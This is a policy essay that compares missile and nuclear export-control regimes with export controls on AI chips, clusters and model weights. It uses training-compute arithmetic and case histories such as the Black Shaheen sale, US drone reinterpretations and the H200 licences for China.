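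The 110-litre limit on mixers shows how a component limit can account for repeated use. At a typical density of 1.75 kg per litre, 110 litres of propellant weighs about 190 kg, less than half of the 400 kg in a motor at the Category I limit. A manufacturer can fill one motor from several batches, so a limit based on the full 400 kg would have missed smaller mixers that can still produce enough propellant.

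Officials can have trouble applying the phrases to actual goods. The handbook says commercial electronics are hard to distinguish from electronics specially designed for re-entry vehicles. The main differences, such as nuclear hardening and resistance to vibration, are usually invisible.

For AI chips, "specially designed" would cover almost nothing, because the same chips run weather models and other scientific software, while "usable in" would cover nearly every processor. The entry for computers is a better template because it combines an intended use with a technical requirement. The EU's lower threshold for data-centre chips similarly depends on both the kind of chip and its performance.

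### Systems that contain a Category I item

A seller could also put a Category I motor into a rocket below the threshold. Under the MTCR Guidelines, a system that includes a Category I item is also Category I, unless the item "cannot be separated, removed or duplicated". For example, a research rocket might have a motor with a total impulse of 1.3 million N·s but be so heavy that it can carry 500 kg less than 200 km. The whole rocket would still be in Category I, because a buyer could take out the motor and put it in a lighter missile.

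The exception is narrow because a buyer who can't remove a part intact from a larger assembly could still dismantle it and learn how to make a copy. The Annex doesn't specify how difficult copying has to be for the exception to apply, so each government has to judge for itself.

The rule would suit AI hardware well. A technician can remove the chips from a server, so a server with listed chips should need the same permission as the chips. US export law already has an entry, 4A090, for computers that contain listed AI chips.

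For model weights, copying is a greater concern than removal. A robot with a listed model's weights in its memory would count as the model unless the buyer could neither extract nor copy the weights. A fine-tuned version would also count, because most of its ability comes from the original weights. The rule wouldn't apply to an app that sends questions to a model in the supplier's data centre, because the app contains no weights. But its user could collect many answers and train another model to imitate them, a technique called distillation, which can reproduce part of the original model's ability.

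### From a training run to a number of chips

Take a training run of 10^26 FLOP that has to finish in 90 days, or 7.78 million seconds. The cluster has to sustain about 1.29 × 10^19 operations per second. The number of chips is

N = total operations / (seconds × peak speed per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful training arithmetic. It is well below 100 per cent because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Meta reported 38 to 43 per cent for its largest Llama 3 model, which it trained in 2024. Nvidia's H100 chip, announced in 2022, peaks at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40 per cent utilisation, the run needs about 32,500 H100s.

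| Chip | Peak, trillion 16-bit operations per second | Duration | Utilisation | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 90 days | 40% | 32,500 |
| H100 | 989 | 30 days | 40% | 97,500 |
| H100 | 989 | 180 days | 40% | 16,300 |
| H100 | 989 | 90 days | 30% | 43,300 |
| H100 | 989 | 90 days | 50% | 26,000 |
| A100 (2020) | 312 | 90 days | 40% | 103,000 |
| Chip at the EU's 6,000 TPP threshold | 375 | 90 days | 40% | 85,700 |
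| B200 (2024) | 2,250 | 90 days | 40% | 14,300 |

If the chip model, running time and utilisation all change together, the number of chips needed ranges from about 5,700 (B200s running for 180 days at 50 per cent) to 412,000 (A100s running for 30 days at 30 per cent). That is a factor of 72, while the estimates of the missile's impulse differed by a factor of two. Of the three inputs, utilisation makes the least difference.

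The number of chips needed also depends on numerical precision. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a developer who could do the whole run in 8-bit arithmetic, at the same utilisation, would need half as many chips. Each chip's TPP would stay the same, since TPP multiplies speed by bit length.

### The network between the chips

Chips have to exchange results during training, so a regulator can also work back from the system threshold to the speed of the network. Developers commonly run many copies of the model at once, each spread over a group of chips and processing different text. After each step, the groups average their calculated corrections to the model so that all copies stay the same.

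Suppose the model has 1 trillion parameters, each copy occupies 256 chips, and one step covers 16 million tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, the step takes 9.6 × 10^19 operations, or about 7.5 seconds at the required speed. A standard averaging method sends roughly twice the full set of corrections, so at 2 bytes per parameter each copy transmits about 4 trillion bytes, or 15.6 billion bytes per chip. If the exchange is allowed a tenth of the step, each chip needs a connection of about 170 gigabits per second. If it can run in the background throughout the step, 17 gigabits per second is enough.

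Traffic is heavier within a group than between groups because the chips in a group share the work of each calculation. The H100 has special links for this traffic, with a combined capacity of 900 gigabytes per second.

A list could include a threshold for network equipment based on such figures, but developers can switch to training methods that need less communication. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind let separate groups of chips train for hundreds of steps between exchanges. This reduced communication by a factor of 500, and the models performed as well as those trained the ordinary way. In the example, the same reduction would lower the average from 17 gigabits to 34 megabits per second per chip, which ordinary long-distance lines could carry. Their largest model had only 400 million parameters, though, and the method may work less well on one 2,500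 times larger.

### Replacing large chips with small ones

A chip with a TPP of 4,800 on 850 square millimetres of silicon falls outside the EU's thresholds. It performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the 90-day run would need about 107,000 chips at 40 per cent utilisation. With more chips to coordinate, utilisation might drop to 30 per cent, and the developer would then need 143,000.

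This would be expensive. If each chip used 400 watts, as an A100 does, 143,000 of them would draw 57 megawatts, compared with 23 megawatts for 32,500 H100s at 700 watts each. Breakdowns would also be more frequent. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on a cluster of 16,384 H100s. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 143,000 would have one about every 21 minutes. The developer would have to save its progress often and keep spare chips ready. But a rich company or a government could afford this.

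Small rocket motors can replace a large one only within limits, because the missile has to carry their casings as well as their propellant. The denominator in the formula for propellant mass reaches zero when s × (R − 1) equals 1. At an exhaust speed of 2,750 metres per second, this happens when the empty mass is about 1.15 times the propellant mass. Beyond that point, a single-stage missile could not carry 500 kg for 300 km however many motors it had. Adding chips also adds communication between them, but a developer can keep adding chips for much longer.

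Developers can also make up for slow hardware by waiting. Half as many chips can complete the same run in twice the time, if they have enough memory and utilisation stays the same. A rocket can't make up for a weak engine by burning it longer. The 440-newton spacecraft engine would take about 55 minutes to deliver the 1.44 million N·s that the missile needs, and its thrust is too low to lift the missile off the ground. A developer who waits longer for a run to finish does risk that competitors may release a better model first.

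A performance threshold for each item therefore works better for motors than for chips. An official who examines one motor can see whether it would be useful in a missile of a given size. To judge what a chip could contribute to a training run, the official also has to know how many other chips the buyer has.

The Annex limits quantities for some exceptions, such as engines that a government allows as spare parts for manned aircraft. The abandoned US framework of January 2025 went further and limited the total computing power that companies could ship to many countries. The standard limit was 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. By the calculation above, a country that put its whole allowance into one cluster could have completed a 10^26 FLOP run in about two months.

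## Presumption of denial and case-by-case review

After officials place an item in a category, they still have to decide whether to allow the sale. The MTCR applies a strong presumption of denial to Category I items and case-by-case review to most Category II items. The United States has applied rules with almost the same names to AI chips bound for China.

### The wording of the rules

Under the only outright ban in the MTCR Guidelines, members will not authorise transfers of production facilities for Category I items "until further notice". CSIS points out that a country that receives a missile factory can become a supplier itself. In *Biden Administration Loosens Missile-Related Export Policy*, Van Diepen, a former acting assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation, calls this ban the regime's only absolute rule.

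For everything else in Category I, from complete missiles to guidance sets, members apply a strong presumption of denial, whatever the purpose of the transfer. A government may approve a transfer only "on rare occasions" and only if it gets binding undertakings from the recipient's government and itself takes responsibility for making sure that the buyer uses the item only as stated.

Officials review Category II exports case by case, weighing the six factors listed earlier with no presumption for or against approval. But a presumption of denial applies if they judge that the buyer intends to use the item to deliver weapons of mass destruction. For example, a satellite company's order for ammonium perchlorate would normally get case-by-case review, but the government should refuse it if persuasive intelligence links the company to a nuclear missile.

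"Case-by-case review" is a slightly misleading name, because the Guidelines require members to consider every Annex transfer case by case, including those in Category I. The two rules differ mainly when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a country with no known weapons programme orders reconnaissance drones. The lack of evidence against the buyer is a good reason to approve the sale if the drones are in Category II, but if they are in Category I, officials also need a positive reason to make an exception.

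### What a presumption does when the seller decides

The Guidelines leave each decision to the "sole and sovereign judgement" of the exporting government. A presumption of denial can therefore affect decisions in ordinary cases, but it can't stop a government that is determined to sell.

Companies apply for licences less often under a presumption of denial. In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security moved some AI chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the bureau predicted that the change would lead to about 100 more licence applications a year. The law firm Fenwick describes refusal under the earlier rule as almost certain, so many companies presumably hadn't bothered to apply.

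A presumption of denial also lets officials refuse a friendly buyer without accusing it of anything. If a government approves a Category I sale, other MTCR members can ask what made the case exceptional.

A government can also be stricter than the Guidelines require. According to CSIS's *Missile Technology Control Regime Reform*, the United States for years set a higher bar than the presumption of denial. Van Diepen dates this policy to September 1993 and describes a traditional American prohibition on all Category I exports to non-members. In one case, recorded in Nonproarchive's *Pages 12-14 from FCO 46-7508* (2023), the US government refused a licence for missile equipment and technology that Pakistan had requested, treating the application as a Category I export. In the 1990s, the United States found that France and Britain were more willing to sell.

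### The Black Shaheen sale

The United Arab Emirates wanted a long-range missile for its combat aircraft, and European companies competed for the order. FlightGlobal reported that Britain at first blocked an offer from GEC-Marconi because the missile's range was close to 300 km. The company redesigned the missile to shorten its range, and Britain then let it compete.

France offered the Black Shaheen, a version of its Apache cruise missile. Barrie, a defence journalist, reported that people close to some MTCR governments thought the sale might break the Category I guidelines, at least in spirit. Times Aerospace's *Hitting on missiles* describes an order for 600 missiles with a stated range of 290 km and a certified payload below 500 kg. On these figures, the missile fell outside Category I and just outside Item 19, the Category II entry for lighter systems with a range of at least 300 km.

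The sellers had calculated the missile's range at sea level, while the United States calculated more than 400 km at altitude. Using the sea-level figure, France and Britain could say that the presumption of denial didn't apply at all, so they didn't have to claim that the sale was a rare occasion. Even at the longer range, the missile would have fallen into Category I only if it could also carry a payload of at least 500 kg.

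Britain made parts of the missile and had to decide whether to license their export. In January 1999 a minister told Parliament that the government had issued no licence but expected to allow exports of sub-assemblies to France, subject to technical safeguards, and another minister repeated this position in December (Hansard 1999). In July 2002 the US Congressional Research Service (2002) wrote that MTCR members had debated the sale for four years.

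At a meeting in Warsaw that September, members added definitions of range and payload to the Annex, including the rule on fuel-efficient flight described earlier. In the Arms Control Association's *MTCR Closes Some Loopholes* (2002), Speier says this rule closed "some very important loopholes".

The new definition did not end such sales. Nonproliferation specialist Jeffrey Lewis pieced together what happened next in *Storm Shadow, Saudi & the MTCR* (Arms Control Wonk, 2011). In October 2006 British officials told American officials that a weapons package for Saudi Arabia would probably include Storm Shadow missiles similar to those sold to the UAE. In April 2007 someone photographed a Saudi aircraft in Britain carrying one. Lewis believed Britain and Saudi Arabia reached an agreement in late 2009, though neither had confirmed it. He couldn't tell whether the United States had consented, and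 he found almost no public protest.

The 2002 definition made it harder to dispute which category a missile belongs in. A seller could still call a sale a rare exception, and the other members could only object. Lewis also points out that a strict reading puts the companies bound by it at a disadvantage. The American company Lockheed Martin could not sell its comparable missile while its European competitors sold theirs.

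### Large drones

The MTCR does not cover manned aircraft, so an F-16 fighter is outside the regime even though it can carry several tonnes of bombs for hundreds of kilometres. The MQ-9 Reaper, a propeller-driven drone, is in Category I because it can carry about 1,700 kg and fly about 1,850 km.

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) describes how the United States tried to change this by amending the rules. American officials presented a white paper to the members in 2017, and in March 2018 they proposed treating drones below a certain maximum speed as Category II. The proposal included a method for determining a drone's speed and a definition of "cruise missile", so that cruise missiles would stay in Category I. The United States revised the proposal repeatedly in response to other members' objections.

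After more than two years without consensus, the White House announced in July 2020 that it would use its "national discretion" to treat a selected group of Category I drones that cannot fly faster than 800 km/h as Category II. The group included the Predator, the Reaper and the much larger Global Hawk, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*. The Tomahawk cruise missile, which flies at about 880 km/h, remained in Category I. The Biden administration kept the policy.

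In a January 2025 memorandum, President Biden allowed more flexible case-by-case review of certain Category I missiles, drones and space launchers for "certain partners with strong export control systems", according to a White House fact sheet. The memorandum still excluded complete production facilities and kept the general policy of not supporting Category I military missile programmes in countries outside the MTCR.

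The Trump administration changed the export policy for drones again on 15 September 2025. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) reports that the State Department would now review drone export requests much as it reviews those for manned fighter aircraft. The most immediate result, according to Al-Monitor (2025), was to open the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9s. In August 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security also eased its controls on drones and their components. Steptoe's *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs* (2026) explains that some of these items had become available from foreign sellers.

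The Annex did not change. It still puts the Reaper in Category I, and the other 34 members are free to treat it that way.

### Reinterpreting a rule without amending the list

Christopher Ford, the State Department official who defended the 2020 decision, argued in New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* that many large drones fall under Category I without posing the kind of nuclear threat the regime was meant to prevent. If he is right, the threshold covers items that members never had a good reason to restrict. Any one of the 35 members can block a correction under the consensus rule, for reasons that may have nothing to do with drones.

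Supporters of the change also point to competitors such as China, which sells large drones and is not an MTCR member. Tom Karako of CSIS notes that Chinese sales come without the restrictions on use that the United States attaches. On this view, a buyer refused by the United States buys a similar drone from China with fewer conditions.

The Guidelines apply the presumption to Category I items regardless of purpose, and speed is not part of the Category I threshold. A government that approves one exceptional sale is following this rule, even if others dislike the decision, but one that moves a whole class of items into Category II has in effect written itself a new rule. Speed is also an imperfect guide to what a drone could do. Germany's V-1 flying bomb of 1944 carried an 850 kg warhead at only about 640 km/h. The Congressional Research Service notes that experts have worried for at least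 25 years that drones could be converted into cruise missiles, although RAND reports in 2014 and 2018 played down the risk.

Van Diepen's main objection is about precedent. In 2018 he warned that weaker controls on drones could later justify weaker controls on conventionally armed ballistic and cruise missiles, since armies increasingly use those too. He criticizes the January 2025 memorandum because other governments can claim the same national discretion to sell to their friends that are American adversaries.

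He gives space launchers as an example. Western governments have long opposed launcher programmes in Iran and North Korea, arguing that a launcher and a ballistic missile are practically interchangeable. That argument becomes harder to make if the United States helps some non-members with launchers while refusing to help them with missiles. *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Crossroads* (Brockmann, Bromley and Héau, 2022) also lists the American reinterpretation among the controversies over the regime's legitimacy.

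The 2020 decision set a published limit of 800 km/h. Another government could adopt the same limit, and anyone could check whether a drone that the United States sold was slower than that. The 2025 comparison with fighter aircraft is much harder to copy or check. The Washington Institute (2025) welcomed the new policy but noted that it was unclear whether the administration would specify which drones it would sell and to whom.

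Case-by-case review also creates work after the sale, because the conditions on a licence are only as effective as the checks on them. *Nonproliferation*, 2004 testimony by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, reported that the Commerce Department had made end-use visits for about 1 per cent of 2,490 missile-related licences. The Defense Department had not used its monitoring programme to check on any of the buyers of more than 500 exported cruise missiles. These figures are old, but a government that replaces refusals with conditional approvals needs many more inspectors.

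### Whether the regime slowed missile programmes

Outsiders cannot count the regime's refusals because members exchange that information in confidence. Sales that companies never proposed leave no record. Most of the published evidence is therefore expert judgement about particular countries.

Karako wants to drop the presumption of denial for close allies, yet he credits it with raising the cost of Scud-like missile programmes, slowing them, and helping to end some of them, in countries "from Iraq to South Africa to Brazil". This concession is more convincing because he is arguing for change. But all three countries had other reasons to stop. Iraq lost a war, and the UN then required it to give up its longer-range missiles. South Africa was ending apartheid and giving up its nuclear weapons, and the United States pressured it directly. Brazil is the strongest example in the regime's favour,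 because it wanted foreign space technology and could get it more easily after it gave up military missiles and joined the MTCR in 1995.

According to NTI, a Washington organisation that works on nuclear risks, China's 1988 sale of DF-3 missiles to Saudi Arabia was the only transfer of missiles with a range above 600 km, apart from American sales to Britain. This is hard to accept because, by most accounts, Iran and Pakistan both obtained North Korea's Nodong missile, with a range of about 1,000 km or more, in the 1990s. The claim is more plausible if it covers only MTCR members, since North Korea has never been one.

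Many of the countries of most concern were outside the MTCR. According to the Acronym Institute, North Korea, Iran, Pakistan and India all pursued longer-range missiles in the 1990s without being members. In 2002 the Congressional Research Service said the MTCR was "generally regarded as successful" in curbing exports, but added that such a regime needs most holders of the technology to join. China, Iran, Israel and North Korea all made cruise missiles and had not joined. The evidence fits a regime that restrained its members and delayed buyers who depended on them, but had little influence over countries that could build missiles themselves or buy from each other.

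Karako also argues that American refusals encouraged drone and missile industries in Turkey, South Korea and Israel and opened the market to China. He notes that Ukraine was flying Turkish Bayraktar drones in February 2022, not American ones. The restrictions may have contributed, but they are not the whole explanation, since Israel was already building drones in the 1970s. The Bayraktar TB2 carries only about 150 kg, so Turkey, itself an MTCR member, could export it without facing the Category I presumption. Some of the blocked demand seems to have moved to smaller drones below the threshold.

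### H200 chips for China

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, with a presumption of denial. Unlike the MTCR's presumption, it targeted particular destinations, so American companies could still sell the same chips to most of their foreign customers.

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security changed the licensing rule on 15 January 2026. Exports to China and Macau now qualify for case-by-case review if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out.

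| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Rule for exports from the US to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 GB/s | Case-by-case review |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 GB/s | Case-by-case review |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 GB/s | Presumption of denial |

The limits appear to have been set to fit existing chips. The MI325X is less than 1 per cent below the TPP limit of 21,000, and the Bureau names it and the H200 as examples of chips that qualify. The Bureau does not connect that limit with anything a buyer could do with a chip.

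An exporter who wants case-by-case review has to certify, among other things, that:

- the sale will not delay orders from American customers or divert manufacturing capacity from them
- the total TPP shipped to China and Macau is no more than half of what US customers have received of the same product
- the chips are not for military or weapons use
- the buyer screens its own customers, including those who use the chips remotely
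- an independent laboratory in the United States has tested a sample from each shipment

A buyer that rents out computing power also may not transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission. The presumption of denial still applies to applications without these certifications, to re-exports from third countries, and to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere.

Two of these conditions, the seller's domestic supply and its share of world production, have no counterpart in the MTCR Guidelines. The MTCR also requires an undertaking from the recipient's government, while the rule requires promises only from companies and none from the Chinese government.

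The 50 per cent cap rises as American customers buy more of the chips. If they have bought a million H200s, China can buy up to 500,000. The Bureau describes the conditions as a way to keep China's computing capability from exceeding that of the United States. The conditions may do that, but they set no fixed limit on China's capability.

### What reached China

By mid-May 2026 the United States had approved about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but none had received any, according to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). The obstacle was in Beijing, where China's planning agency had begun to approve each purchase individually, as Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* describes. In August Tom's Hardware reported the first substantial deliveries,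 roughly 10,000 chips each to ByteDance and Tencent. It said the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced, without giving a reason, that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) puts Nvidia's licensed sales to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October at $2.4 billion for the whole Hopper family of chips, including the H200. It also cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland.

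These two figures are hard to reconcile. If the $2.4 billion had paid for all 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000, but an H200 normally sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Nvidia may have recorded some of the sales in other quarters, or the chip count, which comes from unnamed sources, may be too high.

By the formula in the previous section, 10,000 H200s running for 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation perform about 3.1 × 10^25 operations. The 75,000 that one company could buy under its American licence would perform 2.3 × 10^26 in the same period, more than twice the threshold of 10^26 operations in the rescinded American rule on model weights. China's import controls therefore limited what its companies could train more than the American licences did. The American conditions have hardly been tested, because so few chips arrived.

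The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that the day before Kress's announcement, the United States issued rules that bar advanced American chips from foreign data centres serving Chinese customers remotely. The United States therefore restricted remote access to its best chips while its case-by-case policy for older ones was still in place.

### AI items that could bear a presumption of denial

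The MTCR's presumption of denial has held best for items that members seldom sell to anyone, such as long-range ballistic missiles. It gave way for drones once there was a large export market and a seller outside the regime. The US presumption against exporting H200-class chips to China lasted a little over three years.

Among AI items, the weights of the most capable closed models are the best candidate for a presumption of denial. Their developers mostly sell access and keep the weights, so a presumption against transferring copies would block little existing trade. Governments would need an exception for developers that run their own models in data centres abroad. This could resemble the MTCR's provision for approving transfers on rare occasions, with undertakings from the host government. A presumption would be useless for weights that a developer has already published.

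Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, so a refusal to export them is easy to enforce. But ASML exports nearly all of them, mainly to chip manufacturers in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. The machines are production equipment, so copying the MTCR's ban on exporting production facilities literally would stop the manufacture of most advanced chips. A presumption of denial could work only for named destinations, such as China, for which the Dutch government already withholds licences.

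A presumption of denial for all foreign buyers is not feasible for AI chips, because American companies sell them in very large numbers to customers in dozens of countries. A presumption of denial for a few destinations is possible for the newest chips, and the United States still has one. It will be harder to keep as those countries make more of their own chips. Huawei can make roughly 750,000 AI chips in 2026, according to remarks attributed to the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek in a leaked transcript, which the company has not confirmed.

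Older chips and ordinary network equipment sell too widely for a presumption of denial to last, even against particular countries. Case-by-case review suits them better, if officials consider both the chip and how many chips the buyer already has. A complete cluster of tens of thousands of advanced chips falls between the two approaches. Few buyers can afford one, so officials could examine each order closely, but many of those buyers are ordinary cloud companies in friendly countries. A government that wants to allow such sales and still keep track of the chips needs conditions that continue after delivery.

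## Items that may be supplied only under safeguards

The NSG's trigger list is the clearest example of conditions that continue after delivery. NSG members sell reactors, fuel and equipment to many countries, and a buyer that accepts the group's terms can normally expect a licence. Almost all the applications that members refused were for exports to states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards, according to the NSG's account circulated by the IAEA in May 2026.

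### What belongs on the trigger list

An item meets the EDP test if its maker especially designed or prepared it to process, use or produce special fissionable material, whether or not anyone wants it for a weapon. A pressure vessel for a nuclear power station meets the test even if the owner only wants to sell electricity, because the reactor runs on uranium and turns some of it into plutonium.

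An item's design often shows what it is for. Plants that extract plutonium from used fuel store the plutonium in solution, and enough of that solution in a wide tank could start a chain reaction. One listed design is therefore a cylindrical tank no more than 175 mm across. Few other factories would want such a narrow tank.

The IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016) contains a full edition of the list. Its main groups are:

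- uranium, thorium and plutonium
- reactors and their main parts, such as vessels, control rods and coolant pumps
- heavy water and very pure graphite, which slow down neutrons in some reactors
- plants that enrich uranium, or reprocess used fuel to extract plutonium
- plants that make reactor fuel or heavy water, or convert uranium and plutonium into other chemical forms

Graphite is hard to classify because a block for a reactor can look the same as a block for an industrial furnace. The trigger-list entry covers graphite only if it meets set limits on purity and density and is for use in a reactor. The exporting government decides whether it is for that use. The UK government's *Exporting items on the 'Trigger List'* explains that nuclear-grade graphite always needs a licence in Britain, but counts as a trigger-list item only if it is for a reactor.

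The list also leaves out small quantities. The entry for heavy water starts at 200 kg of deuterium atoms per recipient country per year, or about one tonne of heavy water. The research reactor that made the plutonium for India's 1974 explosion needed about twenty times as much.

### Examples instead of a complete list

The NSG describes the trigger list as illustrative and its dual-use list as definitive. Annex A of the trigger-list Guidelines briefly lists the groups of items, and Annex B clarifies them with examples. The reactor entry covers everything in or attached to the reactor vessel, the equipment that controls the power level, and the parts that contain or control the main coolant. Annex B describes ten kinds of item covered by this entry, and governments reserve the right to control others.

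A manufacturer therefore can't take a reactor part off the list just by changing a dimension, whereas a chip designer facing a performance density threshold may avoid needing a licence by spreading the same performance over a larger piece of silicon. However, exporters can't always tell in advance whether they need a licence for a reactor part, and two governments may read the same entry differently. NSG members acknowledge in the Guidelines that they are still looking for a workable definition of a component part.

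### The terms a buyer accepts

Before a member licenses a trigger-list item, the buyer's government must formally promise that nobody will use it for any nuclear explosive device. The promise covers even a "peaceful nuclear explosion", as India called its 1974 test. Canada had supplied the reactor, and the United States the heavy water, on a promise of peaceful use and without inspections.

Since 1992, a buyer that is not one of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states must also have full-scope safeguards, meaning an agreement with the IAEA that covers all nuclear material in its present and future peaceful activities. Before then, many suppliers asked for safeguards only on what they sold and the material it produced, so a buyer could run an imported reactor under inspection, train its engineers there, and build a second reactor that nobody inspected.

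Inspectors check a plant that handles plutonium by adding what arrived to the opening stock, subtracting what left, and comparing the result with what they measure. If a plant began the year with 100 kg, received 20 kg and shipped 15 kg, it should have 105 kg. If the inspectors find only 97 kg, then 8 kg is missing, which is roughly the amount the IAEA considers enough for a bomb. Seals and cameras help show whether anyone moved material between visits.

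If the buyer's safeguards agreement ends, the buyer must accept a new one that covers at least the supplied items. If the IAEA can no longer inspect, the supplier and the buyer should work out their own checks. A buyer that refuses them should let the supplier take the items back, though this would be very hard with a reactor that had been running for ten years.

The supplier and the buyer also agree on how well the buyer will guard the items against theft. Annex C of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines* gives the criteria. Anyone who later receives the items must give the same assurances as the first buyer. For the most sensitive items, such as enrichment plants and plutonium, the original supplier must also consent to the transfer. Even when a buyer meets every condition, a member should refuse the sale if it isn't satisfied that the item will stay out of weapons programmes.

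The UK government advises exporters to allow four months for it to get assurances from the buyer's government, and a few cases take more than a year. Exporters must also say which country each part came from, because the UK may need that country's consent to re-export the part.

Enrichment and reprocessing plants can make material for bombs directly, so members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group treat them more cautiously. In 2011 they rewrote the rules for these plants, in a notice that EDAM (2012), a Turkish research centre, reproduces. Under the 2016 edition of the rules, the buyer must belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and comply fully with it. It must also accept more intrusive inspections under the Additional Protocol or, for the time being, a comparable regional arrangement. For enrichment plants, suppliers should seek a legally binding promise not to enrich uranium above 20 per cent.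 They should also try to supply the plant in a form that the buyer can operate but not copy.

If the IAEA's board finds that a buyer has broken its safeguards agreement, NSG members support suspending trigger-list sales and hold an extraordinary meeting within a month. Each government still decides for itself whether to stop selling.

### The Zangger Committee's narrower terms

The phrase "especially designed or prepared" comes from Article III.2 of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids parties to supply such equipment, or nuclear material, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material is under safeguards. The treaty doesn't define the phrase. According to the United Nations (2000), 15 supplier states met in Vienna between 1971 and 1974, under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to agree on a definition and on terms for exports. The group, known as the Zangger Committee, still has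 its own trigger list, which it updates in close cooperation with the NSG.

The two lists differ slightly, but the conditions attached to them differ more. The Committee follows the wording of Article III.2, so it requires safeguards only on the supplied items and the material they produce. It also can't list dual-use items, because by definition they are not especially designed or prepared (EDP) for nuclear use. The NSG isn't bound by the treaty's wording, so its members were free to add a dual-use list and demand full-scope safeguards in 1992, and to make an exception in 2008.

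### The exemption for India

India has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It has nuclear weapons and keeps some of its reactors closed to inspectors, so it could not meet the 1992 condition. In July 2005 the United States and India announced that they wanted to trade in civilian nuclear technology. The NSG agreed to an exemption in September 2008, after Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and others had held out for stricter terms.

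India undertook to separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and put the civilian ones under IAEA safeguards. Its plan classed 14 of 22 power reactors, built or under construction, as civilian. India also promised to:

- sign an Additional Protocol
- follow the NSG Guidelines in its own exports
- support efforts to limit the spread of enrichment and reprocessing
- continue its moratorium on nuclear tests
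- work towards a treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons

In return, NSG members may sell India trigger-list and dual-use items for its safeguarded civilian facilities, if the sale meets all the other Guidelines. Members tell each other which trigger-list transfers they have approved. If India tests another nuclear weapon, the exemption doesn't end automatically, but members can call a meeting and follow their usual procedure for suspected violations.

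Supporters, including Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's director general, argued that inspectors would see more of India's programme than before. The 1992 condition had made India choose between foreign reactors and nuclear weapons, and for 16 years it had chosen weapons. On this view, suppliers gave up a condition that had not changed India's policy and got inspections and better export controls in return.

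The Arms Control Association and other critics replied that imports would help the weapons programme indirectly. Suppose a country mines 300 tonnes of uranium a year and its civilian reactors use 250, which leaves 50 for weapons. If it then imports 150 tonnes for the reactors, it can use 200 tonnes of its own for weapons. Inspectors would find nothing wrong, because none of the imported uranium goes into a bomb.

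Critics also considered the exemption unfair to countries that had given up the option of nuclear weapons, because it opened nuclear trade to India while letting it keep its weapons. At a 1995 conference, the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty had endorsed full-scope safeguards as a condition for new supply.

The condition already had exceptions before 2008. It allows supplies that are essential for the safety of existing plants, and Russia relied on this in 2001 to send fuel to India's Tarapur reactors, although most other members objected. The condition also doesn't apply to agreements that a country made before it joined the group. China, which joined in 2004, has cited this exemption to justify reactors it later built in Pakistan.

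No other country has obtained an exemption like India's, and there has been no rush to abandon full-scope safeguards, which counts against the critics' worst predictions. But Pakistan has sought similar treatment without success. Its proliferation record is worse than India's, because the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. India's larger market and its value to the United States as a partner against China must also have helped India get its exemption. A supplier of AI chips would face the same temptation to relax its conditions for large or friendly customers.

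### Conditions for data centres abroad

The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the most ambitious attempt to set conditions on the supply of AI. It covered both chips and model weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) explains. Eighteen close partners could buy chips almost freely, China and other arms-embargoed countries could buy almost none, and the rest faced national limits. A company could exceed those limits if the US government approved it as a data centre operator.

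An approved company from the United States or a partner country had to keep at least 75 per cent of its AI computing power in those countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any other single country. It also had to meet US standards for physical and computer security and report to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Other governments could double their country's limit by signing an agreement with the United States on export controls and security, so governments as well as companies made commitments, as in the NSG.

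The Bureau of Industry and Security never enforced these terms, so nobody can say how well they would have worked. The rule remained in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when the Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the new rule removed both the control on model weights and the approval programme for data centres.

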